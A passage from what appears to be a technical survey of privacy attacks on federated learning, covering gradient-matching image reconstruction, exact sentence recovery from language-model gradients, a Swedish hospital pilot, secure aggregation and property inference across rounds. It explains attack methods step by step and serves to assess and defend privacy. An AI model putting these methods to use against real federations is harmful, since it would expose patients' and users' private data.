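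In tests on classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a server that received each client's model separately judged membership correctly 79.2% of the time. A client that saw only the combined model did so 72.2% of the time. If half the tested records were members, these accuracies correspond to advantages of 0.58 and 0.44. Seeing the model at several stages of training helped, because each version gives the attacker more evidence about the same record.

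This approach works less well on a model that generalises well. The 2026 test by Deng and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing a candidate text's features with an adapter's gradient. The update contains traces of the text once the client has trained on it, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

Both tests require a candidate record to check. An insurer with a customer's file can test whether the customer was in a hospital's training data, but it can't discover people it has no file on. Reconstruction doesn't require a candidate record.

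### How gradient matching recovers an image

The division trick recovers a lone record from a fully connected layer but not from a typical image classifier, which starts with convolutions. Attackers therefore search for an image that would have produced the gradient they observed. The method, called gradient matching, dates from 2019. It has four steps:

1. Start with a guess, usually random noise, for the client's image.
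2. Use the shared model to compute the gradient that this guess would produce.
3. Measure how far it is from the client's gradient.
4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, and go back to step 2.

The attacker knows everything needed for this except the image and its label, and the label is usually easy to infer. In *Inverting Gradients*, the distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. The gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their distance is 0. If g* is the client's gradient and g(x) is the gradient of the guess x, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

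1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ × TV(x)

The last term is the image prior, which expresses what the attacker expects any photograph to look like. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 11, 90, 90 has a total variation of 0 + 1 + 79 + 0 = 80. A noisy row such as 10, 90, 11, 90, 10 has a total variation of 318. Photographs mostly consist of smooth areas with a few edges, so the term steers the search away from noise. λ sets the weight of this term.

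The prior makes the results harder to judge because it would remove noise from any starting image, even if the gradient contained no information about the client's photograph. A smooth picture is therefore evidence of a leak only if it resembles the photograph in ways the prior could not have supplied.

### The dispute over images

Early demonstrations produced striking pictures, but mostly with small networks, small images and tiny batches. Researchers disagree about whether the method would work against current networks.

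Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that earlier attacks failed to recover images because they searched badly. They think very different images are unlikely to produce nearly the same gradient, although many researchers had assumed that this could happen and would prevent any search from identifying the right image. Each entry of the gradient gives an equation that the image must satisfy, and a network usually has far more weights than an image has pixels. A 32 × 32 colour image has only 3,072 numbers to find.

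They supported the argument with an experiment on a small network, adding random noise to 100 images and measuring how much the gradients changed. Even with strong noise, the average distance from the original gradient stayed below 0.1. The gradients of images recovered by *iDLG*, an early attack, were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the original. A noisy copy of the right image thus fits better than the attack's result, so the attack had stopped before finding a solution. Restarting it several times did not help.

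The argument is weaker for batches. Fan and colleagues give an example in which two different batches have the same summed gradient. The slope of x² is 2x, so the slopes at 3 and −1 add up to 4, as do the slopes at 0 and 2. They analyse only the case where different single inputs have identical gradients. Having more equations than unknowns also doesn't guarantee that a search will find the solution, even a unique one, because the objective being searched may give no indication of where it is.

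The FedLeak attack matches only a selected part of the gradient and adds a penalty on the gradients of the guessed data. It assumes the attacker is a passive server that does not know the clients' data distribution or normalisation statistics. In tests with settings taken from federated learning studies and industrial software libraries, it reportedly still reconstructs images with high fidelity.

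Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They also assumed a passive server but gave it strong advantages. The server had the labels, each client took a single training step, and most tests used a batch of one image. They repeated each attack many times with different settings.

| Network | Images | What the attack recovered |
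|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | 32 × 32 pixels, batch of 16 | Recognisable structure |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | 32 × 32 pixels, batch of 16 | Nothing meaningful |
| Swin-T | 224 × 224 pixels, one image | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 224 × 224 pixels, two images | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T | 224 × 224 pixels, one image | Traces of colour |
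| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | 224 × 224 pixels, one image | Almost entirely noise |
| Three object detectors | Street and household scenes, one image | Noise or faint colour |

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same size and differ only in the order of operations. Normalisation rescales the values inside a network. Batch normalisation, a common form, does this during training with averages computed from the client's own images, so the gradient depends on averages of the same images the attacker is trying to recover. When Valadi and colleagues had clients use fixed averages instead, the resistant ResNet-18 became vulnerable. So did one of the object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, though clients don't normally train it with fixed averages.

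### Is the information missing or just hard to find?

An attack may fail because the gradient doesn't determine the image or because the search went wrong. Valadi and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases with a test that doesn't run the attack. They follow a straight path from random noise to the client's true image and, at points along it, compare a small step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. If the step towards the image reduces the gradient distance more than any of the random steps, the attacker can use the gradient to move towards the image.

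The score is the proportion of cases in which a random step does better. A score near 0 means the attacker has information to guide the attack, and a score near 1 means there is none. With normal training, the three object detectors scored 0.88 to 0.97. YOLOv8-nano scored 0.00 with fixed averages, the setting in which the attack worked. The full attack failed in every setting with a high score.

The test came out differently for two networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, in versions adapted to small images. They scored 0.01 and 0.09 respectively, so the gradient pointed towards the true image almost all the way, but the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues then started the attack from the true image with noise added. The result got worse as they added more noise, which suggests that the gradient added little to what the starting image already contained. They conclude that many images fit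 these gradients about equally well.

The disagreement with Fan and colleagues is sharpest here, because their explanation, that the search stops too early, fits the same results. If many images produce nearly the same gradient, a failed attack should end with a wrong image whose gradient matches the client's almost perfectly. If the search stops too early, the mismatch should still be clearly larger than for the true image, as it was in Fan and colleagues' small network. Comparing the final mismatches for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T would be a direct way to decide between the two explanations.

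The YOLOv8-nano results show why failed attacks should be interpreted cautiously. The gradient distance changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path to the true image. In the usual single-precision arithmetic, the attack produced a uniform grey picture, and it worked only after the researchers switched to double precision. A test in single precision alone would have wrongly suggested that the network was safe.

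Valadi and colleagues' attack also differs from Fan and colleagues' attack, FedLeak, because it compares whole gradients rather than selected entries. It can give some layers more weight than others, which partly approximates matching selected entries. Nobody has run FedLeak on the same networks, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

The negative results have several limits. The researchers tested each setting on one image, and they chose the large image because Swin-T was vulnerable on it, so it may not have been the worst case for the other networks. They judged success largely by eye because the usual similarity score, SSIM, was a poor guide. It was higher for the ConvNeXt-T image they counted as a failure (0.343) than for the ResNet-18 images they counted as a success (0.054), though the images differ in size. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems,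 which develops federated learning software, so it would be useful for others to repeat the experiments, though the affiliation is no reason to reject them.

Valadi and colleagues also exclude attackers who have a generative model or other detailed knowledge of what the client's images look like, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger. An earlier method, GradViT, used statistics from another pretrained network to reconstruct 224 × 224 pixel images from the gradients of vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16.

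On balance, a passive server is unlikely to recover recognisable photographs from a large modern network with ordinary batches unless it already knows a lot about them. This conclusion does not cover a group of hospitals that train a small convolutional network on low-resolution scans. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical imaging setups resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also stress that an update is not harmless just because no image can be recovered from it, since attributes and distributional properties, among other things, may still be extractable.

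### Exact recovery of text

The strongest attacks on text test candidates instead of gradually adjusting a guess. The attack in *DAGER* checks every word in the vocabulary against the space spanned by the gradient of the first attention layer, then builds sentences from the words that pass.

The test stops working when the tokens' vectors span the whole space of possible vectors, because every word then passes. This can happen once a batch has as many tokens as each vector has entries, a number called the hidden dimension. For GPT-2, a batch of 48 texts with 16 tokens each reaches this limit.

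A passive client is in a worse position than a server because it sees only the sum of the other clients' gradients, so all of their tokens count towards the limit. Shrikanth and colleagues got past the limit in this setting. In their attack, a client subtracts its own gradient from the change in the shared model and then repeats four operations.

The attack starts by listing the words in the combined gradient and working out a signal for each word that reflects what came after it. In the targeted models, the first feed-forward layer receives each token's vector before it has been mixed with its neighbours, so the attacker can compute this layer's activations for every word in advance. The gradient is a sum of these known activations multiplied by unknown signals, and the attacker solves for the signals. The attack still works after the test in *DAGER* has failed because the activations are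 typically four times as long as the token vectors, and because the limit applies to the number of different words rather than to all tokens.

Next, it builds candidate sentences word by word. A language model's features after "the patient was" depend only on those three words, so the attacker can compute the same features as the client. If a client's text continued with "discharged", the output layer's gradient row for "discharged" contains those features. At each step, the attacker keeps the few continuations that best match the gradient in this way and to which the language model assigns high probability.

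The attacker then checks each candidate sentence as a whole. A sentence that was in the training data should have contributed to the gradient rows of all its words by the same factor. Common words such as "the" appear in many sentences, so their rows won't match. The attack accepts a sentence if at least three of its words have the same factor and one of them is near the end, which rules out half-complete sentences.

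Finally, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from the sum and starts again. Suppose that two sentences contain the word "fever" and contribute 0.7 and 0.2 to some entry of that word's row. The attacker sees 0.9, which matches neither. After recovering the first sentence from its other words, the attacker can subtract its 0.7, leaving the second sentence's 0.2.

This subtraction accounts for about half of the sentences recovered in the researchers' standard test, in which four clients each trained on 32 film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven further passes recovered another 49. The attack recovered nothing without the comparison with the output layer's gradient, and 48 sentences without using the language model to assess plausibility.

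### How far the text result reaches

The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly when the combined gradients contained up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, which is the length of the model's token vectors. The main tests combined the gradients of 4 to 32 clients with 8 to 128 sentences each. One configuration reached exactly four times the hidden dimension, using GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, and 16 clients with 64 sentences each. These client numbers are realistic for a federation of companies or hospitals, but far below the hundreds or thousands of phones in a typical cross-device round.

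Recovery depends mostly on the total number of sentences in the sum, not on how many clients they come from. With 512 sentences in total, the attack recovered 41% to 43%, whether they came from 64 clients with eight each or four clients with 128 each. As the total grows further, recovery falls to zero.

Most tests cut sentences off after 8 or 16 tokens, so a "sentence" is often only the beginning of a longer one. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, with four clients holding eight texts each, the attack recovered every text when the cut-off was between 16 and 48 tokens, but far fewer at 96. A fifth of the texts it accepted were wrong at 64 tokens and a third at 96, so the perfect precision that Shrikanth and colleagues report for their main tests does not extend to long texts. Short fragments can still be harmful. Those recovered from the Enron emails included a name with a home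 address and another with a phone number.

In the basic setting, each client sends a single gradient, as in FedSGD, although the researchers call the protocol FedAvg. They also tested 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps, and recovery did not change. This is surprising because local steps move each client's model away from the shared one, but the weights probably barely moved in these tests. In *DAGER*, recovery also held up well at a low learning rate and deteriorated at a higher one.

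The attack also depends on the model's architecture. Pythia and GPT-J run their attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, which makes the word signals computable, but most recent language models run them in sequence. On GPT-2, a sequential model with tied embeddings, a reduced version of the attack recovered 38 of about 2,200 sentences and wrongly accepted 19 others. On Mistral-7B, a larger sequential model with untied embeddings, it recovered 7 of 32. The attacker also needs the full model's gradient, whereas many federations exchange only adapters.

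Shrikanth and colleagues report that three older attacks, including the one in *DAGER*, recovered no sentence exactly, even with few tokens. This is partly because the scoring counts a sentence that lacks only its last token as a failure. The attack in *DAGER* can't find that token because the model only predicts it and never takes it as input.

The attack takes little compute. On a single graphics processor, it recovered 91% to 100% of 32 sentences in about a minute or less, and 84% to 100% of 64 sentences in 11 to 19 minutes. A server in the plain protocol has a much easier task, since it receives each client's gradient separately. A client with eight sentences of 16 tokens contributes only 128 tokens, well below the limit for any of these models.

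### Why text and images differ

Text was at first harder to recover than images. Gradient matching makes small changes to a guessed input, but words are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly. Early attacks that gradually adjusted word vectors tended to recover some of the right words but in the wrong order.

The discreteness of text became an advantage when attackers switched from adjusting guesses to testing candidates. A vocabulary has perhaps 50,000 entries, and a computer can check them all. A 16 × 16 pixel colour patch has 768 numbers with 256 possible values each, so a computer cannot check every possible patch, let alone every possible image. An attacker has to reconstruct an image by gradually adjusting a guess, which works only if the gradient indicates how to improve it.

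Reconstructions are also easier to check for text than for images. A candidate sentence is either exactly right or wrong, and if it is right, its gradient matches the observed one to within rounding error. The attacker can then be confident of the result and subtract its gradient cleanly to expose the next sentence. Subtracting the gradient of an almost correct image leaves an error that may be larger than the contribution of the next image in the batch.

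The shared model is also more useful to the attacker when the data is text than when it is images. The attacker can use a language model trained to predict the next word to score how plausible a candidate sentence is, so the shared model itself serves as the prior. An image classifier doesn't measure how natural a picture looks, so the attacker needs a separate prior, either a crude rule such as total variation or a generative model.

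The different results for text and images therefore do not conflict. They may or may not extend to other kinds of data, such as tables of hospital patient records. Tables resemble text in that many columns have few possible values, and networks for tables often start with a fully connected layer, where the division trick applies.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) had to judge the risk for this kind of data when Region Halland, a regional health authority, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In autumn 2022, their project became the first pilot in which IMY gave legal guidance on a new technology before its use. During the project, the partners tested their federated system without real patient data.

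A central legal question was whether the partners would be disclosing patient data to each other. According to IMY's final report on the pilot, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), two attacks made this possible. Either partner would already have the materials for an attack, the joint model and its own records. The partners estimated that an attack would also take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks of work.

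One attack was membership inference. Because all the patients in the data have heart failure, learning that a person with a certain age, sex and blood group is in the data reveals their diagnosis. The other was model inversion, in which the attacker feeds the model an invented patient and changes the values step by step until the predicted risk of readmission is close to 1. According to IMY, a patient with those values was then probably in the training data.

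A high predicted risk of readmission is doubtful evidence that a model trained on a particular patient. A good model gives a high risk to any patient who resembles those who were readmitted, whether or not it trained on them, and a low risk to many patients it did train on. An attack that searches for inputs with a high predicted risk would therefore produce a typical high-risk patient, much as the generative attack of Hitaj and colleagues produced a typical face. Membership inference is a better argument that the model leaks information about individual patients, and its strength depends on how far the model overfits.

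IMY concluded in its *English Summary* that obtaining the other partner's data would be "possible, albeit cumbersome". It therefore treated the exchange as a disclosure of personal data, which needs a legal basis. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception might apply. It stressed that its conclusion did not cover all federated learning, and suggested reducing the risk by limiting the model's complexity, preventing overtraining and adding noise through differential privacy.

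Valadi and colleagues say the project was not extended because of IMY's review, and they present this as an example of the harm that uncertainty about gradient inversion can do. IMY's report does not prohibit the project or mention gradient inversion or any other attack on individual updates. The partners told IMY that the guidance had been valuable for their further work. One of the researchers on Valadi and colleagues' study works at AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the two healthcare providers in the pilot.

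More precise evidence on image reconstruction would probably not have changed the assessment, because the data were tabular, the attacks were of a different kind, and IMY asked whether a partner could obtain personal data, not how likely the partner was to try. Showing that membership inference fails on the actual model would have been more relevant.

In its 2025 report to the government, *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024*, IMY includes federated analysis among the techniques that can strengthen privacy, recommends more public funding for research on them, and calls for clear guidance because legal uncertainty holds back innovation. This is consistent with the 2023 assessment, which concerned one configuration without added protection.

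A June 2026 report from a Swedish government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen's *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), recommends that public bodies use privacy-enhancing techniques more, and identifies perceived legal uncertainty as one of the obstacles. It covers federated learning, but recommends that the first shared service the state builds be for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs.

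## What summing over clients hides and what it does not

Secure aggregation, a form of secure multiparty computation, shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects a client well in a single round with many participants. The protection weakens if all of the client's records share a property, the client takes part in many rounds, or the group of participants changes from round to round.

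### Random masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol developed at Google for phones. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

The three hospitals from the first example can use this method. Each multiplies its gradient by its number of X-rays, which gives 200 for Hospital A and 300 each for B and C. The server needs only the sum, 800, which it divides by the 1,000 X-rays to get the average gradient of 0.8. Suppose A and B agree on the mask 614, A and C on 275, and B and C on 903. Results wrap around to stay between 0 and 999, so 1,089 becomes 89 and −878 becomes 122.

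| | Contribution | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 | + 614 + 275 | 89 |
| Hospital B | 300 | − 614 + 903 | 589 |
| Hospital C | 300 | − 275 − 903 | 122 |
| Total | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The server can't work out A's contribution from the message 89, because a random mask makes every message from 0 to 999 equally likely. Any three contributions that add up to 800, such as 500, 100 and 200, fit the three messages equally well.

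Real clients mask every entry of the update. Each pair can agree on a short secret and expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers, so they don't need to exchange millions of random numbers. They can mask their record counts the same way, so the server doesn't learn how many X-rays each hospital holds.

Phones often lose their connection during a round, which leaves masks that do not cancel. If Hospital C drops out after A and B have sent their messages, the server has 89 + 589 = 678, which includes 178 left over from the masks that A and B share with C. To allow for dropouts, each client beforehand splits the secret that generates its masks into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. More than half of the clients must combine their shares to rebuild the secret. The server collects enough shares to rebuild C's secret, subtracts the 178 and gets 500, the correct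 total for A and B.

This repair creates a new risk. If C was only slow, its message of 122 may arrive after the server has rebuilt its masks, and the server can then calculate C's contribution as 122 + 178 = 300. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a private random mask as well, and give the other clients shares of that mask too. Honest clients help the server rebuild a client's paired masks if it dropped out, or its private mask if it finished, but never both.

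With 1,024 clients and an update of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Computation is a bigger problem in large groups, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the paired masks as a major bottleneck. Clients can save work by sharing masks with fewer partners. *ACCESS-FL* (Nazemi, Mandalari and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number to two for networks where clients rarely drop out. But a client's two partners could then expose its update by giving their masks to the server, so this method is suitable only for federations whose members do not collude.

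### What the guarantee covers

The server learns from the masked messages only what it can infer from the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues illustrate this with the gradient rows that reveal words. With secure aggregation, the server learns that one or more clients in the round wrote a certain word, but not which ones.

Secure aggregation's guarantee does not limit what the sum reveals. *Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Cyclic User Association* (2025) is part of the research on perfect security, where the messages contain no information beyond the sum. Even a perfectly secure protocol gives the server the sum, which is roughly what an ordinary client can work out from the changes in the shared model. The server can therefore also use the attack that recovers exact sentences from the combined updates of several clients.

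The guarantee also depends on how the other parties behave. If Hospital A cooperates with the server, they can subtract A's contribution and obtain the sum for B and C. If A and B both cooperate, C has no protection. The server passes on the public keys that clients use to agree on masks, and Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that it could impersonate clients at that stage. An active server can also get around the summing by sending each client a different model. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) recovered clients' labels this way in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*.

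Finally, the guarantee applies to each round separately. It does not cover what the server can learn by comparing the totals of many rounds.

### How averaging affects a property

A short calculation shows how much protection the sum offers against property inference. Suppose the adversary reduces each record's gradient to a single score, chosen so that records with some property, such as a foreign accent, score higher on average by D. Among records that are alike in this respect, the scores have a standard deviation of s. The signal is the shift caused by the property divided by the standard deviation of whatever the adversary observes, which is D/s for a single record.

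If a client averages k records that all have the property, the shift is still D, but the random differences partly cancel and their standard deviation falls to s/√k. The signal is therefore

D√k / s

Larger batches help the adversary here, because they average out everything except the property.

Now suppose the server sees the average over N clients with k records each, and only one client has the property. That client contributes 1/N of the average, so the shift falls to D/N. The standard deviation falls to s/√(kN). Dividing one by the other gives

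D√k / (s√N)

If the adversary combines T independent rounds that include this client, the signal grows by a factor of √T. When scores follow a bell curve, each signal value corresponds to an AUC. The table uses D/s = 0.5 and k = 16.

| What the adversary observes | Signal | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| One client's batch of 16 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Average over 100 clients | 0.2 | 0.56 |
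| Average over 100 clients, 100 rounds | 2 | 0.92 |

Summing over 100 clients reduces a strong signal to almost nothing, but 100 rounds restore it.

The calculation assumes that the adversary knows from shadow data which score to use and that score's normal value. It also assumes that D stays constant, although D usually shrinks as the model improves. Other assumptions matter more because they affect how the signal grows.

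Apart from the property, differences among a client's records must be independent to cancel in the average. In practice, the records share other traits, such as the microphone that recorded them, whose effects do not cancel however many records the client averages. If these traits shift the average of a client's batch with a standard deviation of c, the signal cannot exceed D/c.

The rounds must also be independent. If the same 100 clients take part every time, their lasting traits add the same background to every total, and further rounds stop helping. If the other clients change between rounds, their traits average out as well, which makes a client's property easier to detect.

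The formula for N clients assumes that only one of them has the property. If a share q of them has it, the shift is qD and the signal is qD√(kN)/s, which grows with N. With the same values of D/s and k, and 5% of clients having the property, the signal is 1 for 100 clients and 10 for 10,000. Summing over more clients therefore hides each client better, but makes it easier for the adversary to detect a property that a fixed share of them has.

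### Measured effects of batch size and client numbers

Measurements agree with the prediction about batches. Li and colleagues varied the batch size while keeping the private fact the same for the whole batch, and all four of their attacks improved as batches grew. Seeing several rounds helped most with batches of four and less with larger ones, because the single-round attack on those was already close to its maximum. The formula predicts the same pattern. With D/s = 0.5, the AUC for one round is 0.76 with four records, 0.92 with 16 and 0.998 with 64.

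Li and colleagues conclude that aggregating data is not enough to protect gradients from inference. Their experiments support this for aggregation over one client's records. Summing over clients with different data weakens the signal, and they did not test that case.

Melis and colleagues (2019) tested this with 4 to 30 participants. The adversary had to identify the rounds in which the victim's batch contained a property that no other honest client's data had. For two combinations of task and property on face photographs, the AUC was still about 0.8 with 12 participants and fell further as more joined.

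These results are also close to what the formula predicts. An AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a signal of about 1.2. With 12 participants, the adversary sees the sum of 11 updates, so one update alone would give a signal of about 1.2 × √11 = 4 and an AUC above 0.99, in line with the near-perfect scores between two parties. With 30 participants, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.7. One approximate figure can't confirm the formula, but it suggests that the signal falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clients.

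Text was harder to hide than other data. When the adversary tried to identify who wrote a review, the AUC for some reviewers barely fell even with 30 participants. Melis and colleagues suggest that this is because these reviewers used unique combinations of words. The formula assumes that every client adds noise to the score, but if only one client uses a certain word, the others add nothing to that row of the embedding gradient, and the sum doesn't hide that client's contribution.

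An attack can fail even in a small federation. In the FedAvg tests with three to five participants, the adversary missed two of the faces.

### Changing participation turns rounds into equations

In most large federations, only some clients take part in each round. Suppose a different pair of Hospitals A, B and C takes part in each round, and the server sees only the total of that pair's scores for some property.

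| Round | Hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 6 |
| 2 | B and C | 7 |
| 3 | A and C | 3 |

Each hospital's score is counted in two of the three totals, so the totals add up to twice the sum of the scores. That sum is 16 / 2 = 8. Subtracting the total for B and C, which is 7, leaves 1 for A, and the same method gives 5 for B and 2 for C. B's high score suggests that it has the property, although the server never had access to B's update alone.

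Real contributions change from round to round because the model and the batches change. If the totals were 6, 8 and 3, the same calculation would give 0.5 for A, 5.5 for B and 2.5 for C, and B would still stand out. With more rounds than clients, the server can use regression to find the values that best fit all the totals.

To separate the clients' contributions, the server generally needs at least as many rounds as clients, and the groups taking part must differ enough. If all three hospitals take part every time, every round gives the same equation and the server can't separate them. Full participation is common among small groups of organisations and protects them from this calculation, but a single dropout can remove that protection. If one round includes A, B and C and the next only A and B, the difference between the totals estimates C's contribution.

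*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) recovers clients' whole updates from their sums. It assumes that the server does not know who took part in each round, only how often each client did over a longer period, for example three times in rounds 1 to 5. Operators collect such counts to check that training does not drain phones' batteries. The attack searches for a record of participation that fits both the counts and the sums, then solves for the updates.

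On simulated updates made of random numbers, the attack recovered the complete record of which clients took part in each round, for up to 1,024 clients, when it had enough rounds. On updates from FedAvg, it usually did so for 100 clients, with about 10% taking part in each of 200 rounds. The researchers then used the updates of a gender classifier to try to infer whether a client's photographs included people of a certain race. The AUC of this inference fell quickly as more clients were included in the sum, but it stayed high when the researchers first separated the sum into individual clients' updates.

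In the main experiments, the server kept the shared model fixed between rounds, which a passive server would not do. This makes a client's updates more alike and the equations easier to solve.

### PROLIN

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, developed a fully passive attack called PROLIN. It recovers one score per client instead of a whole update, so errors in thousands of separate entries don't accumulate. The server follows four steps:

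1. In every round, it computes updates on shadow batches with and without the property and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them. The classifier multiplies each entry of an update by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
2. It applies the classifier to the round's total.
3. It uses regression over all rounds to estimate each client's average score.
4. It looks for the combination of clients with and without the property that best explains the totals, taking into account how well the classifier worked in each round.

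The second step works because the score of a sum equals the sum of the scores. For example, suppose two clients send the updates (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the classifier's weights are 2 and −1. The scores are 0 and 6. The server sees only the total, (4, 2), but the score of that total is 6, the sum of the two clients' scores.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested whether PROLIN could find the clients whose data contained a particular image. Five of the 50 clients had the image, and 10 clients took part in each of 300 rounds. They used FedAvg to train a small image classifier, with each participating client making one pass over its data per round. The server knew which clients took part in each round and held 10% of the original training images as shadow data.

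The PROLIN experiments used the F1 score to measure success. An attacker who correctly identifies four of the five clients and wrongly accuses one other has an F1 score of 0.8, and one who accuses all 50 has a score of 0.18. PROLIN's highest scores in two of the membership tests were 0.79 and 0.86. In the first test, a version of the attack by Lam and colleagues reached 0.83 after 20 rounds, but its score then dropped quickly. PROLIN's score was more stable, which matters because an attacker doesn't know in which round the attack works best.

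PROLIN needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of clients, to reach a stable result. Its scores fell when the number of clients rose to 100 and then 200 while the number holding the image stayed at five. They also fell when each client had more images, since one image then has less influence on the update.

The clients in some of these tests had only 25 images each, so the results don't show that PROLIN could find one record among a hospital's thousands. A property that all of a client's records share should be easier to find. A single record changes the client's average by only D/k, so its signal falls as 1/√k, while the signal of a shared property grows as √k. Kerkouche and colleagues expect PROLIN to work for any property that a classifier can detect in updates, but apart from membership, they tested it only for finding clients that sabotage the training.

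### Does the server know who took part?

Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that the attacker knows which clients participate. Kerkouche and colleagues argue that the server knows this because it selects the clients. Within a single round, Kerkouche and colleagues are right, since the server in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues must know which clients dropped out to remove the right masks.

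To combine rounds, the server must also recognise the same client each time. This is easy with hospitals or banks, but phones can use new keys in every round, and an operator could choose not to record which device took part. That would make the attack harder, although Lam and colleagues show that participation counts can partly replace the missing records.

### Selecting clients in fixed groups

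*Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) proposes that the server prevent disaggregation by dividing the clients into fixed groups of T, whose members either all take part in a round or all stay out. Their contributions always appear together, so no combination of totals can separate them. If Hospitals A and B form one group and C and D another, the server can calculate A + B and C + D but never A alone. The paper calls this a multi-round privacy of T. When the server selects clients at random, the multi-round privacy is 1 with high probability, so the server can isolate a single client.

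If one member of a fixed group is offline, the others must wait. Fixed groups also protect only the individual member. The server can still isolate the group's total, which replaces N with T in the earlier formula. With a group of ten, the one-round signal in the example is 2/√10 = 0.63, and it grows over time. The server may eventually learn that somebody in the group has a certain property, which could be harmful if the ten have something in common, such as an employer.

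### Bounds on what a sum reveals

The attacks show what an adversary can learn, while mutual information can give an upper limit. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, proved a limit for one round of FedSGD, treating the other clients' updates as noise that hides the victim's. In simplified form, the information that the sum contains about one client's update is at most

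C × d / ((N − 1) × B) + (d / 2) × log(N / (N − 1))

N is the number of clients, B is the batch size, d is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary from record to record, and C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both parts fall roughly as 1/N. This agrees with the earlier calculation, because the signal falls as 1/√N and the information in a weak signal is proportional to the square of the signal.

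In experiments with a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimated leakage fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch with 20 clients. It rose with the number of rounds and fell as batches grew.

The finding about batches and that of Li and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. In a larger batch, each record has less influence on the update, so the update reveals a smaller part of the batch, but a property that all the records share becomes easier to detect.

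The bound gives little protection against property inference, because the answer to a yes/no question is only one bit of information. With 100 clients, the second part of the bound allows about 0.007 bits per direction, so a model whose gradients vary in 10,000 directions could reveal about 70 bits in a round. The actual leakage may be much lower, but the bound does not rule out that one of those bits is whether the patients come from intensive care. 5% of the information in a batch of photographs could also be hundreds of bits.

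The other reason is that Elkordy and colleagues assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Under this assumption, no client has the lasting, distinguishing property that the adversary is looking for. They note that their method could be extended to clients with different distributions, but that the result would be more complicated.

Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even if a few clients are badly exposed. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) examines when the randomness of the other clients' updates could provide a formal privacy guarantee without added noise. That randomness can't guarantee privacy for the only client that uses a certain word, because the other clients' updates add none to that word's embedding row.

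### From small federations to millions of phones

The experiments with real models involved at most a few hundred clients. Bonawitz and colleagues give an example of a phone system with 10,000 clients per round, drawn from 10 million. In the earlier calculation, restoring the signal of a single update takes as many rounds with the victim as there are clients in each sum, which is 10,000 here. Each phone takes part in only one round in 1,000 on average, so the adversary would need 10 million rounds, or 19 years at one round per minute. PROLIN needs at least as many rounds as clients, so it would take about as long.

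A passive server is therefore very unlikely to infer an ordinary property of one phone's data from such sums, though this depends on the size of the federation. For a keyboard in a language with 20,000 users and 1,000 clients per round, each phone takes part in one round in 20, so the server would need 20,000 rounds, or about two weeks, to receive 1,000 batches from one phone. But 1,000 independent batches of 16 messages would require 16,000 messages, far more than most people write in two weeks, and repeating messages would add little new information.

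If the model has a separate embedding table and a vocabulary that includes rare words, the sum reveals a word that only one phone in the round uses, however many phones take part. The server may not know who wrote the word, but a surname or an address can itself identify the person. Sums over more phones also reveal more about groups, such as the share of phones in a region whose owners have started to write about an illness.

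Summing protects federations of organisations much less, because they have only five to ten clients per round. Summing over ten clients divides the signal by about three, and a hospital's larger batches can increase it by more than that. If a hospital uses a batch of 256 X-rays, all from the same type of scanner, and D/s is again 0.5, its own signal is 8. After averaging with nine hospitals that use different scanners, the signal is still 2.5, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96 in a single round. Other traits that the hospital's X-rays share would lower this figure.

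## Leakage through other messages and side channels

Secure aggregation hides only what goes into the sum. Many systems also send other small messages, such as averages that keep training stable, or replace the update with something that looks less sensitive. Computers produce unintended signals too, such as the order in which a server writes to its memory. Several of these messages and signals reveal information about the client's data.

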